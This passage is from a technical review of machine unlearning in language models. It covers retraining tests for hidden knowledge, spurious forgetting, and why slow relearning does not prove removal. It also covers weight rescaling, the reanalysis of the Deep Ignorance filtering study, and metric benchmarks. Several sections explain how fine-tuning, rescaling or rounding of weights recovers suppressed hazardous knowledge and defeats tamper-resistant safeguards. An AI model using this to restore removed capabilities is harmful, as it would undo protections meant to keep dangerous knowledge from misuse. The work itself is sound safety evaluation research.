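A network that never learned T or V should score at chance on V after training on T. Deeb and Roger checked this for Random Birthdays with a model that had not trained on the invented names. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Some of the difference probably comes from picking the best of many measurements, so T taught the model little or nothing about V.

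The same check is much harder for facts from pretraining, because it requires a comparable model that was never trained on them. For these facts, independence depends on how carefully the researchers chose the questions. For WMDP, they removed questions that tested a skill through a common template, along with apparent near-duplicates, which left 785 of 3,260.

Questions about unrelated facts can still share a pattern in how the tester wrote them. If the correct year usually fell between the wrong ones, for instance, a network could learn from T to pick a middle option. Testers could check for such patterns by adding questions about events after the network's training data ended. Without such patterns, retraining on T should leave accuracy on those questions at 25%.

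MMLU provides the weakest evidence of the three datasets. Its subject areas share little information, but general knowledge and reasoning can help with many exam questions. A model that retained none of the forgotten material might therefore do better than chance once retraining had restored its ability to answer exam questions. General knowledge and reasoning help much less with exact dates, so the results on Years are stronger evidence.

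### Facts added by fine-tuning

For Random Birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and training on wrong answers. Guessing alone gives at least 25%, so retraining recovered almost nothing in those two cases. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, success on benchmarks such as TOFU may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining. However, they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

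The test can be very sensitive to small errors in this dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the forgotten information. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates with unique names, most of the recovery disappeared for two forgetting methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. They do not explain why a few flawed entries had such a large effect.

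### A later test with fewer retraining facts

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, retrained models on much smaller shares of the forgotten facts. They made two 3-billion-parameter models forget facts about celebrities, retrained them on 10% or 30% of those facts, and tested them on the rest with three-option questions. The table shows accuracy on these held-out facts. SSIUU is their own forgetting method.

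| Forgetting method | Llama, 10% | Llama, 30% | Qwen, 10% | Qwen, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 27.8% | 42.9% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 46.7% | 47.6% | 58.8% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 23.3% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 29.4% |

All the models started at 0%, because Yang and colleagues used only questions that the treated model had answered wrongly. If retraining merely randomized a model's answers, accuracy would rise to about 33%, the rate for guessing among three options, without any memory of the facts. Only scores above 33% are therefore evidence of recovery. Gradient ascent and RMU clearly exceed this on Llama, but NPO does not. A score well below 33% does not prove removal, since a model that retraining hardly changed would keep giving the same wrong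 answers.

The same correction changes how to interpret another of their experiments. They retrained the models on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the forgotten facts and report that most recovered some of the target knowledge. But the Llama models scored between 13% and 33%, no better than guessing. The clearest case of recovery was the Qwen model treated with gradient ascent, which reached 64%.

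They also ran the test on TOFU, where retraining on 10% of the forget set raised RMU's ROUGE-L score on the rest from 14 to 88, close to the original model's 90. However, a forget set of 1% of TOFU has only 40 questions, normally about two authors, so the facts are not independent. A network that had never trained on those authors might also improve by learning how the answers begin.

Yang and colleagues traced how individual units in the network contributed to the forgotten answers. After most forgetting methods, units that favoured the right answer kept much of their influence, but other units had begun to suppress it. SSIUU penalises the growth of this suppression during forgetting. If the same units suppress many facts, retraining on a few of those facts could weaken the suppression of all of them.

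### Why training on other facts can help

Hinton and Plaut (1987), Harvey and Stone (1996) and Atkins and Murre (1998) found similar effects in small networks, where training on some associations could restore other, forgotten ones. Associations in a network share weights, so an adjustment that repairs some can also repair others damaged by the same disturbance.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, describe a case of accidental forgetting in which the same fine-tuning that hides old facts later brings them back. They trained a small language model on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. Each attribute, such as hometown, had a separate list of possible answers for each group. They then fine-tuned the model only on new people whose answers came from B's lists.

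Recall of the facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as training on the new people continued, then later declined slowly and permanently. Since the fine-tuning data contained no facts about group A, the recovery could only have come from information that had survived in the weights. When the new answers came from both lists, recall declined steadily and never collapsed. A loss of performance without a loss of the stored knowledge is called spurious forgetting.

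To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that links keys to answers. The key for fact i is

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

where μ is a part that all keys share, eᵢ is specific to the fact, and α sets how much they have in common. In language, the shared part might come from a sentence pattern such as "The hometown of … is". Early in fine-tuning, the network's internal state h for an old fact changes at approximately the rate

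dh/dt = −α · δ

where δ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the internal states for the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move together.

For example, suppose the correct hometown of someone in group A is Boston. The network gives Boston a score of 5, other cities on A's list 1, and cities on B's list 0. If fine-tuning adds 7 to the score of every city on B's list, those cities score higher than Boston. But Boston still scores higher than every other city on A's list, so removing the shift would restore the right answer. In the simple network, the correct answer still scored highest on its own list for most of the old facts, even at the lowest point of the collapse.

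The recovery depends on normalization, a step in language models that rescales the internal state to a fixed size. When the state contains a large common shift, rescaling shrinks the part that identifies a particular fact. This does no harm at first, because the network has not yet learned the individual new facts. Once it has, the shift interferes with recalling them correctly, so further training reduces the shift and the network recalls the old facts again. Changes specific to each old fact continue to accumulate and cause the final decline.

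Palit and colleagues confirmed the explanation in the language model trained on biographies. When they subtracted the average change in the output scores from the scores for each old fact, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an existing language model, on new facts and tracked real facts it had answered correctly beforehand. Recall of the old facts recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people, but not when they linked real products to their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues explain that the type of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the common shift remains useful and training never reverses it. In both cases, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

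The evidence from realistic models comes only from OLMo 2 1B, and the two kinds of new facts also differed in other ways. Still, the distinction between shared and fact-specific changes helps explain the T/V test. Training on T can restore V if a shared change hides both, but it is much less likely to help if the forgetting method changed each fact separately.

### Recovery from loosely related text

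The retraining data does not have to come from the same list of facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model on text from and about the Harry Potter books, then made it forget the material. They retrained it on parts of that material that never mentioned Hermione Granger and asked questions whose answer was her name. After light forgetting, the model answered correctly more than 70% of the time. They found a similar result for TOFU, where the target was a book title missing from the retraining data. Recovery became harder the longer they applied the forgetting methods.

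In another experiment, a model retrained on general facts that GPT-4 had written about the main characters again completed passages from one of the novels more accurately, although the retraining text contained none of those passages. However, the model had memorised the passages in an extra round of fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show how easily text memorised in pretraining would return.

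A simpler experiment shows how strongly the result depends on links between the retraining data and the target. A model memorised lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared a set number of times. Hu and colleagues made it forget the lists, then retrained it on extracts that stopped at "Anthony". The table shows how often the model then produced "Anthony Mark".

| Retraining steps | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
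|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

"Mark" did not appear after "Anthony" in the retraining data, and the column for a single appearance serves as a control. If retraining had taught the model to continue with "Mark", the model should have done so even when the pair had appeared only once in the earlier training data. The association must therefore have come from the earlier training. Other retraining texts brought back the pair less often, in 20% of cases for lists of English female names and 9% for gibberish.

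### Shared subject or shared sentence form

These results suggest that text on a similar subject brings facts back, as a 2025 benchmark called BLUR concluded. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that similar sentence structure matters more. BLUR had compared retraining sets of different sizes after one epoch, so the larger sets gave the model more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry.

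That comparison used ROUGE-L, which also rises when a damaged model starts writing normal sentences again. Their experiment on TOFU is more informative because it counts an answer only if it contains an author's exact full name. The forgotten questions asked for the full names of authors born in a certain place or on a certain date. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, and another contained full-name questions about different authors. To measure how similar two sentences are in form, they used

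Similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other) / (length of the longer sentence)

The set with the same sentence form was more similar to the forgotten questions (0.45 on average) than the set about the same authors (0.23). In one comparison, the same-form set had brought back 80% of the names after 23 steps, while the same-author set had brought back none, even though it contained the names. These percentages are rough because the forget set covered only ten authors, but the pattern also held for other forgetting methods and a second model.

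As a control, which many recovery tests lack, Yoon and colleagues took a reference model that had never seen the ten authors and retrained it on both sets. It produced none of the names at any point. The names the treated model recovered therefore came from its earlier training.

In one study, forgetting methods mainly suppressed the standard opening of the answers, such as "The full name of the author is", and affected the names less. Given this opening, a model treated with gradient ascent completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Training on similar questions about other authors restores the opening, and the model then produces the name.

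A test on real knowledge gave a similar result. After a Llama model had forgotten material about Harry Potter, questions of the same form about other fictional worlds improved its answers considerably. A passage about Harry Potter had little effect, even though it contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions.

Another of their experiments separates form from subject less clearly. The forgotten text was part of a review article about ACE, an enzyme that helps to regulate blood pressure. Retraining on a version that kept the article's sentence patterns but replaced the key terms with nonsense restored most of the lost knowledge. Retraining on text that copied the form of the test questions restored less. But only the nonsense version still contained the name ACE, which may have contributed to the recovery.

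Sentence form is unlikely to explain all of the recovery that Deeb and Roger found, because their forgetting methods used plain statements and their retraining used multiple-choice questions. However, T and V had the same format. Repeating the test with different formats for T and V would show how much the shared format contributes to the recovery.

### When nothing comes back

A failure to recover V could mean either that the facts are gone or that the test was too weak to expose them. One way to check the test is to apply it to a model that certainly still has the facts. Deeb and Roger trained only the first half of a model's layers on invented birthdays, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers, so the facts stayed in them, and applied gradient difference to the second half to suppress some of the birthdays and keep the others. Accuracy was 35% on the suppressed birthdays and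 82% on the rest. Retraining on T raised accuracy on V to 83%, so the test can recover facts that have been selectively hidden.

The test might still fail if the facts are each hidden in a different place in the model, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. Undoing the suppression of the facts in T would then not restore those in V. Low recovery of the fine-tuned birthdays could therefore mean either that the method removed them or that it suppressed each one separately.

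The form of the retraining data creates another uncertainty. Yoon and colleagues tried to make forgetting more robust by rewriting the forgotten questions in many different ways before applying gradient ascent. After 50 steps of forgetting, retraining no longer brought back any names. But the retraining questions kept the original sentence form, so their similarity to the forget set fell from 0.45 to 0.22. Retraining on questions that matched the rewritten versions would be a harder test. Better evidence of robust forgetting is that the model also no longer produced the names when given the opening of the answer.

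The T/V test also cannot measure the removal of a general skill such as programming. Practice on some programming tasks improves performance on others even in a network that never had the skill, so success on V would not show that the forgetting method had left any of the skill in place.

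## Why slow relearning does not prove removal

Researchers often judge what a network still holds by how quickly it relearns the forgotten material. They conclude that the information was still there if relearning is fast, and that it was gone if relearning is slow. Barez and colleagues, for example, write that relearning time gives insight into the "depth of unlearning". In a University of Oxford press release about a language model trained without certain biology texts, Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, says that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training.

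Relearning speed does not prove whether a network's weights still contain an answer. A network can relearn an answer slowly even though its weights still contain it, and can quickly learn one that they contain nothing about. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that information content alone cannot guarantee slow recovery.

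### Hitting time

The hitting time is the number of updates a network needs before its loss on the target data falls to a set level:

τ = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

θₜ denotes the weights after t updates, L the average loss on the target examples, and ε the chosen loss level. E averages over any randomness in the fine-tuning. If the loss never falls to ε, the hitting time is infinite. Savings and the anamnesis index compare step counts of this kind, which depend on both the fine-tuning procedure and the network.

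Developers who publish a model's weights would like to guarantee that nobody can restore the information in fewer than, say, 1,000 updates. Rosati and colleagues call such a guarantee a certificate. A certificate uses some property of the published weights to derive a minimum number of updates, or hitting time, that must hold even for the fastest procedure it covers. They ask whether that property could be mutual information, which Deeb and Roger use to define removal.

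### Information kept, relearning slow

Their first model has a single weight θ, which is also its output. The loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is the correct label. The target example is labeled +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every other example is labeled 0.

Suppose the model starts at θ = 0 and trains on a target example with label +1 and four other examples with label 0. With a step size of 0.5, each update moves the weight halfway towards the current label. If the target comes first, the weight rises to 0.5, and the other four examples then halve it to 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.03125. If the target comes last, the weight stays at 0 until the final update and ends at 0.5.

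Someone then fine-tunes the model on the target example alone with a step size of 0.1. Each update multiplies the distance to the label by 0.9 and the loss by 0.81, so the hitting time for a loss of 0.01 is

τ = ln(starting loss / 0.01) / (−2 ln 0.9), rounded up

| | Target first | Target last | Never trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight if the label is +1 | 0.031 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight if the label is −1 | −0.031 | −0.5 | 0 |
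| Does the weight reveal the label? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss before fine-tuning | 0.469 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Updates to reach a loss of 0.01 | 19 | 12 | 19 |

In both trained models, the sign of the weight determines the label with certainty, so both hold the full one bit of information. But the model that saw the target first needs 19 updates, the same number as a model that never saw it. Its savings are zero, so a tester who relied on savings would wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

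The example depends on storing the weight exactly. Rounding it to the nearest 0.1 would turn 0.031 into 0 and erase the label. The example also doesn't test differences in learning speed, since the three models differ only in where they start and the loss shrinks by the same factor at every step in all of them.

Rosati and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They gave it a fixed amount of training on a target task at different points in a longer run on ordinary text. The model tended to relearn the task faster when this training had come later. They did not measure how much information the weights held in these runs, so only the one-weight model supports the claim that this amount stayed equal.

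### Information absent, relearning fast

In the second example, the input x is either +1 or −1, the correct answer equals the input, and the model outputs a·x. The forgetting method has set the weight a to 0, so the model outputs 0 for every input and no one can learn anything about the answer from it. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One update with a step size of 1 therefore moves a to 1, and the model then answers correctly for every input.

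If the correct answer were the opposite of the input, forgetting would still leave a = 0, and one update would move the weight to −1. After forgetting, the weight contains no information about which rule the model once followed, so it meets the strict definition of removal. Recovery is quick because the input already contains everything the task needs and the fine-tuning data supply the rule. A guarantee that uses mutual information alone therefore cannot ensure that relearning takes more than one update, at least if it covers all models and allows this kind of fine-tuning.

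Features that a large pretrained network already computes can also help it learn a new task. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a small BERT language model to tell world news from business news. BERT had not been trained on this task before, although its original training text may have included similar articles. It reached their target in about 75 updates, while a network with random weights had not reached it after 1,000.

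### Same outputs, different learning speed

Two networks can also give identical outputs for every input and still learn at different speeds. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. It returns the input unchanged both when a = b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1. Fine-tuning then has to raise the product from 1 to 2.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other one. For an input of 1 and a step size of 0.001, the first update raises the product to about 1.002 in the first network and 1.100 in the second. The increase is about 50 times as large in the second network, although both networks gave the same output for every input before the update. They also hold the same information, because either pair of weights can be calculated from the other pair and the rescaling.

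A guarantee calculated from information content must give both networks the same minimum hitting time. That minimum cannot exceed the faster network's hitting time, even if the other network never relearns the task. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and the correct answer equals the input. The settings a = 0, b = 1 and a = 0, b = 0 both give an output of 0 and contain no information about the answer. One update with a step size of 1 solves the task from a = 0, b = 1. At a = 0, b = 0, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights, though almost any small random change to them would let it start learning.

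Rosati and colleagues tested the effect on BERT. They first trained it to recognise four news topics, then applied a forgetting method that pushed its activations for world and business news towards those for the other two topics. Its accuracy at telling world news from business news fell from 91.7% to about 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Relearning took 252 updates on average over three runs, more than three times as many as BERT had needed without any earlier training on the topics. By the usual reasoning, such slow relearning would mean that the method had removed the knowledge thoroughly.

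They then rescaled the weights of one treated network in a way that left its outputs and the representations they examined unchanged. The rescaled network relearned in 25 updates instead of 280, so most of the slowness had come from the scale of the weights. However, this was a single network, and the experiment doesn't show how much information the forgetting method had left in it. Both versions relearned fastest at the highest of the three learning rates tried, so a higher rate might have been faster for either.

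Sometimes a tester can cancel such an effect by tuning the learning rate. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained one layer on top of a frozen Pythia model. The layer initially gave the same output for every input. It typically reached 70% accuracy after one update, after about 300, or not within 500, depending on the scale of the frozen weights below it. Changing the scale had exactly the same effect as changing the learning rate, so choosing a suitable rate for each run would have made all the runs identical, except where the scale was zero. But the rescaling of BERT made some weights change faster and others slower, so no single learning rate could undo it completely.

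### A filtered model and its reanalysis

Casper's remark about the model with "no basis" for dangerous capabilities concerned a much larger experiment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on all the text. For another, they used a filter to remove every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, roughly 9% of documents.

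O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered model improved but remained well below the unfiltered one. They report that it was more than ten times as resistant as models protected only after training. They add that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on what the worst attack could achieve.

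Rosati and colleagues rescaled the filtered and unfiltered models without changing their outputs. They then fine-tuned the models on multiple-choice questions from the biology part of WMDP and tested them on 100 others.

| Model | Median updates to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
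| Filtered, as published | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The unfiltered model had been trained on all the biology texts, but rescaling slowed its relearning so much that it took longer than the filtered model to reach 60%. A tester who saw only the relearning curves would have wrongly concluded that the unfiltered model was the one that lacked the information.

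In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues go further and call the original resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model. Later they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget, which is all the evidence supports. They tested one filtered and one unfiltered model, and the three runs in each condition differed only in the order of the fine-tuning data. With 100 held-out questions, sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points, so the difference between 45.3% and 42.7% means little.

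The reanalysis also stopped after 293 updates, so it can't show whether rescaling would close the gap over 10,000 updates. It used plain gradient descent at one learning rate, whereas a fair comparison would tune the rate for each model. It didn't include an unfiltered model rescaled to learn faster, either. Rosati and colleagues argue that a guarantee has to hold for the version of a model that learns fastest, and the fastest unfiltered version might still have learned faster than the fastest filtered one.

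O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, and that three other language models could each answer the same 32% of the questions without seeing the question. They therefore excluded those questions from their main multiple-choice test. The reanalysis used the full set, and fine-tuning on it may have taught the models such shortcuts along with some biology. The slowed model's final score of 42.7% is also lower than the 52.8% that O'Brien and colleagues measured for the unfiltered model before any fine-tuning. Rescaling does not change the unfiltered model's answers, so fine-tuning may have damaged the model, although the two studies may have presented the questions differently.

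Other evidence for filtering depends less on speed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. This fine-tuning quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted material much as RMU does. The filtered models' scores did not improve. A rise would have suggested that the knowledge was already in the weights, as in the T/V test.

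The lead researcher has since become more cautious about filtering, for reasons other than rescaling. O'Brien (2026) writes in an online post that filtering alone is insufficient for models with published weights, because attackers can fine-tune them on relevant data or put the missing information in the prompt. He worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture". The paper had already reported that filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

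### Training that resists fine-tuning

Some developers train models to make later fine-tuning slow. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks make little progress. This training rewards a long hitting time, which it can achieve without removing the information, by making the relevant gradients small or pointing them in unhelpful directions. The slowed unfiltered model is a simple example of relearning becoming slower while the knowledge stays in place. Slow relearning also wouldn't establish whether the suppressed models of Glarou and Jaggi still contain the knowledge. A damaged network may relearn slowly because it is slow to learn anything.

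This kind of resistance has held up poorly when other researchers tried different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because two earlier evaluations had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. They also cite studies in which researchers undid the effects of existing resistant-training methods within several hundred steps or fewer. Training against certain simulated attacks probably slows those attacks, but a different learning rate or set of examples moves the weights along a different path.

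A fair test requires tuning the defence as well as the attack. *TamperBench* (2026) searches a thousandfold range of learning rates for its fine-tuning attacks. It also runs 30 trials to find good settings for two defences, Booster and a version of TAR.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, even well-tuned ones. They think developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning onerous enough.

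### What a relearning cost measures

A relearning test measures how difficult recovery is with a given procedure and budget. If no run reaches the target in 10,000 steps, the information may still be in the network. That result may still be what a developer most needs to know when the aim is to hinder misuse, because an attacker cares how much effort recovery takes, whether the training restores access to old information or teaches it again.

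The budget should be measured in whatever is scarce for the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. If so, the number of distinct examples needed for recovery is a better measure of difficulty than the number of updates.

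The procedure should include any change that an attacker could easily make to the weights before fine-tuning begins. Rosati and colleagues count only the updates after this preparation, so testers should report the effort it takes separately. They also ask testers to report the form in which the developers published the weights and which weights the fine-tuning could change. A later tester may still find a faster way to relearn the material, which would lower the measured effort even though the network contains the same knowledge as before.

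## Checking whether the metrics themselves can be trusted

Researchers can test a metric by training some networks with the target information and others without it, then checking whether the metric's scores separate the two groups. They need this indirect test because nobody can look up what a treated network still contains and compare the metric's score with the truth. Dorna and colleagues built such a test into OpenUnlearning in June 2025, and two studies from 2026 extended it.

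### Networks with a known history

The check needs a positive pool of networks that trained on the target information and a negative pool of networks that never did. The tester scores every network, reversing the metric if necessary so that a higher score means more knowledge. The metric's faithfulness is

Faithfulness = AUC = Pr[a random positive network scores higher than a random negative one]

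This is the AUC from membership inference, applied to whole networks instead of training examples, so 1 again means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

Suppose the target information is a set of facts about invented authors, and a metric based on word overlap gives these scores:

| Positive pool: trained on | Score | Negative pool: trained on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original questions and answers | 0.9 | The same questions with false answers | 0.5 |
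| The same answers, reworded | 0.8 | Other authors only | 0.4 |
| Biographies containing the facts | 0.3 | Biographies of celebrities | 0.2 |

Pairing each positive network with each negative one gives nine pairs. The positive networks with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all three negative ones, but the one with 0.3 scores higher only than the one with 0.2. The AUC is therefore 7/9, or 0.78. The best cutoff lies between 0.5 and 0.8 and classifies five of the six networks correctly. The exception is the network with 0.3, which learned the facts from biographies and doesn't phrase its answers like those in the test.

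Dorna and colleagues filled their pools with these six kinds of network so that a metric could not score well just by detecting a familiar answer format. They used five learning rates and saved each network after 5 and 10 epochs, which gave 30 networks per pool. All were Llama models with 1 billion parameters, and the target was 400 questions about 20 of TOFU's invented authors.

With only thirty networks per pool, an AUC of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.04 if the networks were independent. They are not fully independent, because each training run supplies two of them. A difference in AUC of 0.02 or 0.03 is therefore weak evidence that one metric is better than another. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a metric can reach an AUC of 1 even if the gap between the two pools' scores is tiny.

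### Scores after rounding and relearning

Neither pool contains a network that a forgetting method has changed. A metric could separate the pools perfectly and still give a low score to a network that has only learned to answer "I don't know". Dorna and colleagues therefore added two robustness tests on roughly 400 networks treated with eight forgetting methods. They excluded networks that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness. For each metric, they kept only the networks that scored below its best cutoff, because a tester would wrongly conclude that these had forgotten if the metric failed.

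One test rounds the weights to 4 bits. If m is the score before rounding and m′ the score afterwards,

Q = min(m / m′, 1)

A rise from 0.20 to 0.25 gives Q = 0.80. A rise suggests that the network had kept some knowledge that the metric didn't detect. Dorna and colleagues used only networks treated at a low learning rate for this test, because rounding restores the most knowledge in those networks.

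The other test trains the treated network and the retrained reference on the forget set for one epoch. Both scores should rise, but the treated network's score should not rise faster. With Δ = m′ − m,

R = min(Δ(reference) / Δ(treated), 1)

If relearning raises the metric from 0.20 to 0.50 on the reference network and from 0.20 to 0.80 on the treated network, R is the ratio of the two gains, 0.30/0.60, or 0.50. This test treats fast recovery as a sign that the metric missed something. But Rosati and colleagues showed that relearning speed also depends on the scale of the weights, so a metric can get a poor R even when it scored the network correctly.

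The metric's robustness is the harmonic mean of Q and R, 2QR/(Q + R). Its overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness. A harmonic mean is low if either value is low.

In May 2026, the activation-patching study by Lee and colleagues pointed out a gap in these formulas, which penalise only increases. Rounding can also make a network write worse sentences. That lowers its ROUGE score regardless of what it knows, and the original formula still gives the metric full marks. They therefore penalise changes in both directions:

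Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

R = 1 − |Δ(treated) − Δ(reference)| / (|Δ(treated)| + |Δ(reference)|)

A fall from 0.20 to 0.10 after rounding gets Q = 1 under the original formula and 0.67 under this one.

### Which metrics did well

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve metrics. Lee and colleagues tested twenty, again with two pools of 30 networks, and used 150 treated networks for the robustness tests. The table shows some of the results from June 2025 and May 2026. The robustness figures are not directly comparable because the formulas differ.

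| Metric | Faithfulness, 2025 | 2026 | Rounding, 2025 | 2026 | Relearning, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
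| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| CKA | – | 0.65 | – | 1.00 | – | 0.01 |
| Logit lens | – | 0.93 | – | 0.96 | – | 0.81 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | – | 0.97 | – | 0.97 | – | 0.90 |

Extraction strength had the best overall score in the 2025 study, and in the 2026 study it was the best of the metrics that need only the tested network's outputs. The truth ratio separated the pools better than any other output metric in both studies, but it did badly under relearning. The probability of a reworded answer was among the least faithful metrics but did well under relearning, which raised it by similar amounts in treated networks and the reference.

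Membership inference looks fragile under rounding in the 2025 test and stable in the 2026 test. Part of the change comes from the new formula, which penalizes increases less, so a doubled score gets 0.67 instead of 0.50. The rest probably comes from the choice of networks. The 2026 collection included higher learning rates, and rounding undoes fewer of the changes made at those rates. A robustness score therefore depends on the treated networks in the test as well as on the metric.

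CKA failed on two counts. Its low faithfulness fits the earlier point that representations can change shape without losing information. Lee and colleagues report that even brief fine-tuning shifts representations.

The Unlearning Depth Score came first overall with 0.95, ahead of the logit lens with 0.90. However, it is Lee and colleagues' own metric, and it measures each network against a retrained reference. Networks in the negative pool resemble that reference by design, which gives the score an advantage over metrics that use only the tested network. The earlier check of the score, on networks that had missed a known share of the target facts, also held at 8 billion parameters, where networks that missed 10% of the facts scored 0.10 and those that missed half scored 0.46.

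Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could use their score to avoid running rounding and relearning tests on every network. It could help them choose which networks to test in full. But their relearning test trained for only one epoch at one learning rate, so a stable score in that test is weak evidence that a network would resist a determined attempt to recover what it forgot.

### A model that handles images

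*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach in October to thirteen metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. BLEU had the best overall score. It counts the short word sequences that an answer shares with the correct one. The KS test is the statistical test behind TOFU's forget quality, and Min-K% is a membership inference attack that uses the least probable tokens.

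| Metric | Faithfulness | Rounding | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.950 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.921 |
| Truth ratio | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.896 |
| KS test | 0.991 | 0.900 | 0.727 | 0.888 |
| Fill-in-the-blank accuracy | 0.626 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.766 |
| Min-K% | 0.816 | 0.959 | 0.555 | 0.755 |
| Classification accuracy | 0.604 | 0.978 | 0.930 | 0.740 |

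The truth ratio, which was faithful but fragile in the text-only studies, was now very robust but only moderately faithful. ROUGE did much better than before. A ranking of metrics from one model and dataset therefore may not hold for another. Chen and colleagues add that the success of BLEU and ROUGE-L may depend on how closely the answers' wording matches the reference text.

The overall score hides a serious weakness in the two accuracy metrics, whose faithfulness is not far above chance. Fill-in-the-blank accuracy still ranks above Min-K%, which separates the pools much better, because an AUC of 0.5 means no information but counts as halfway to perfect in the harmonic mean. A metric that gave every network the same score would have an AUC of 0.5. If the robustness tests counted it as perfectly stable, its overall score would be 0.67, higher than two of Dorna and colleagues' twelve real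 metrics. Rescaling the AUC so that chance counts as zero would put Min-K% (0.67) above fill-in-the-blank accuracy (0.40). Testers should check faithfulness first and discard metrics that fail on it.

### Facts from fine-tuning and facts from pretraining

All these pools use facts that researchers added by fine-tuning. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested in October whether networks forget such facts in the same way as facts from pretraining. They compared real faces and landmarks with invented people and landmarks that they had taught the model. They then applied NPO with identical settings to LLaVA-1.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured performance on the forget set after each epoch.

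Performance on the fine-tuned facts collapsed within the first epoch, while performance on the pretrained facts declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when Chew and colleagues averaged over eight forgetting methods, partly because some methods removed almost nothing and others badly damaged the model. They explain the gap by saying that many methods work like fine-tuning in reverse, and that recently fine-tuned facts are relatively isolated, while pretrained facts are tied to much else that the model has learned.

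They also offer a proof that forgetting pretrained facts has a cost. Restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes facts that fine-tuning added and leaves the model's earlier knowledge intact. No such version exists for facts from pretraining. Suppose the score on those facts must fall by γ, and moving the weights by one unit of distance can change that score by at most K. The weights must then move at least γ/K. If a move of distance d lowers performance on other material by at least μd²/2 − ε₀d, the loss is at least

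μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

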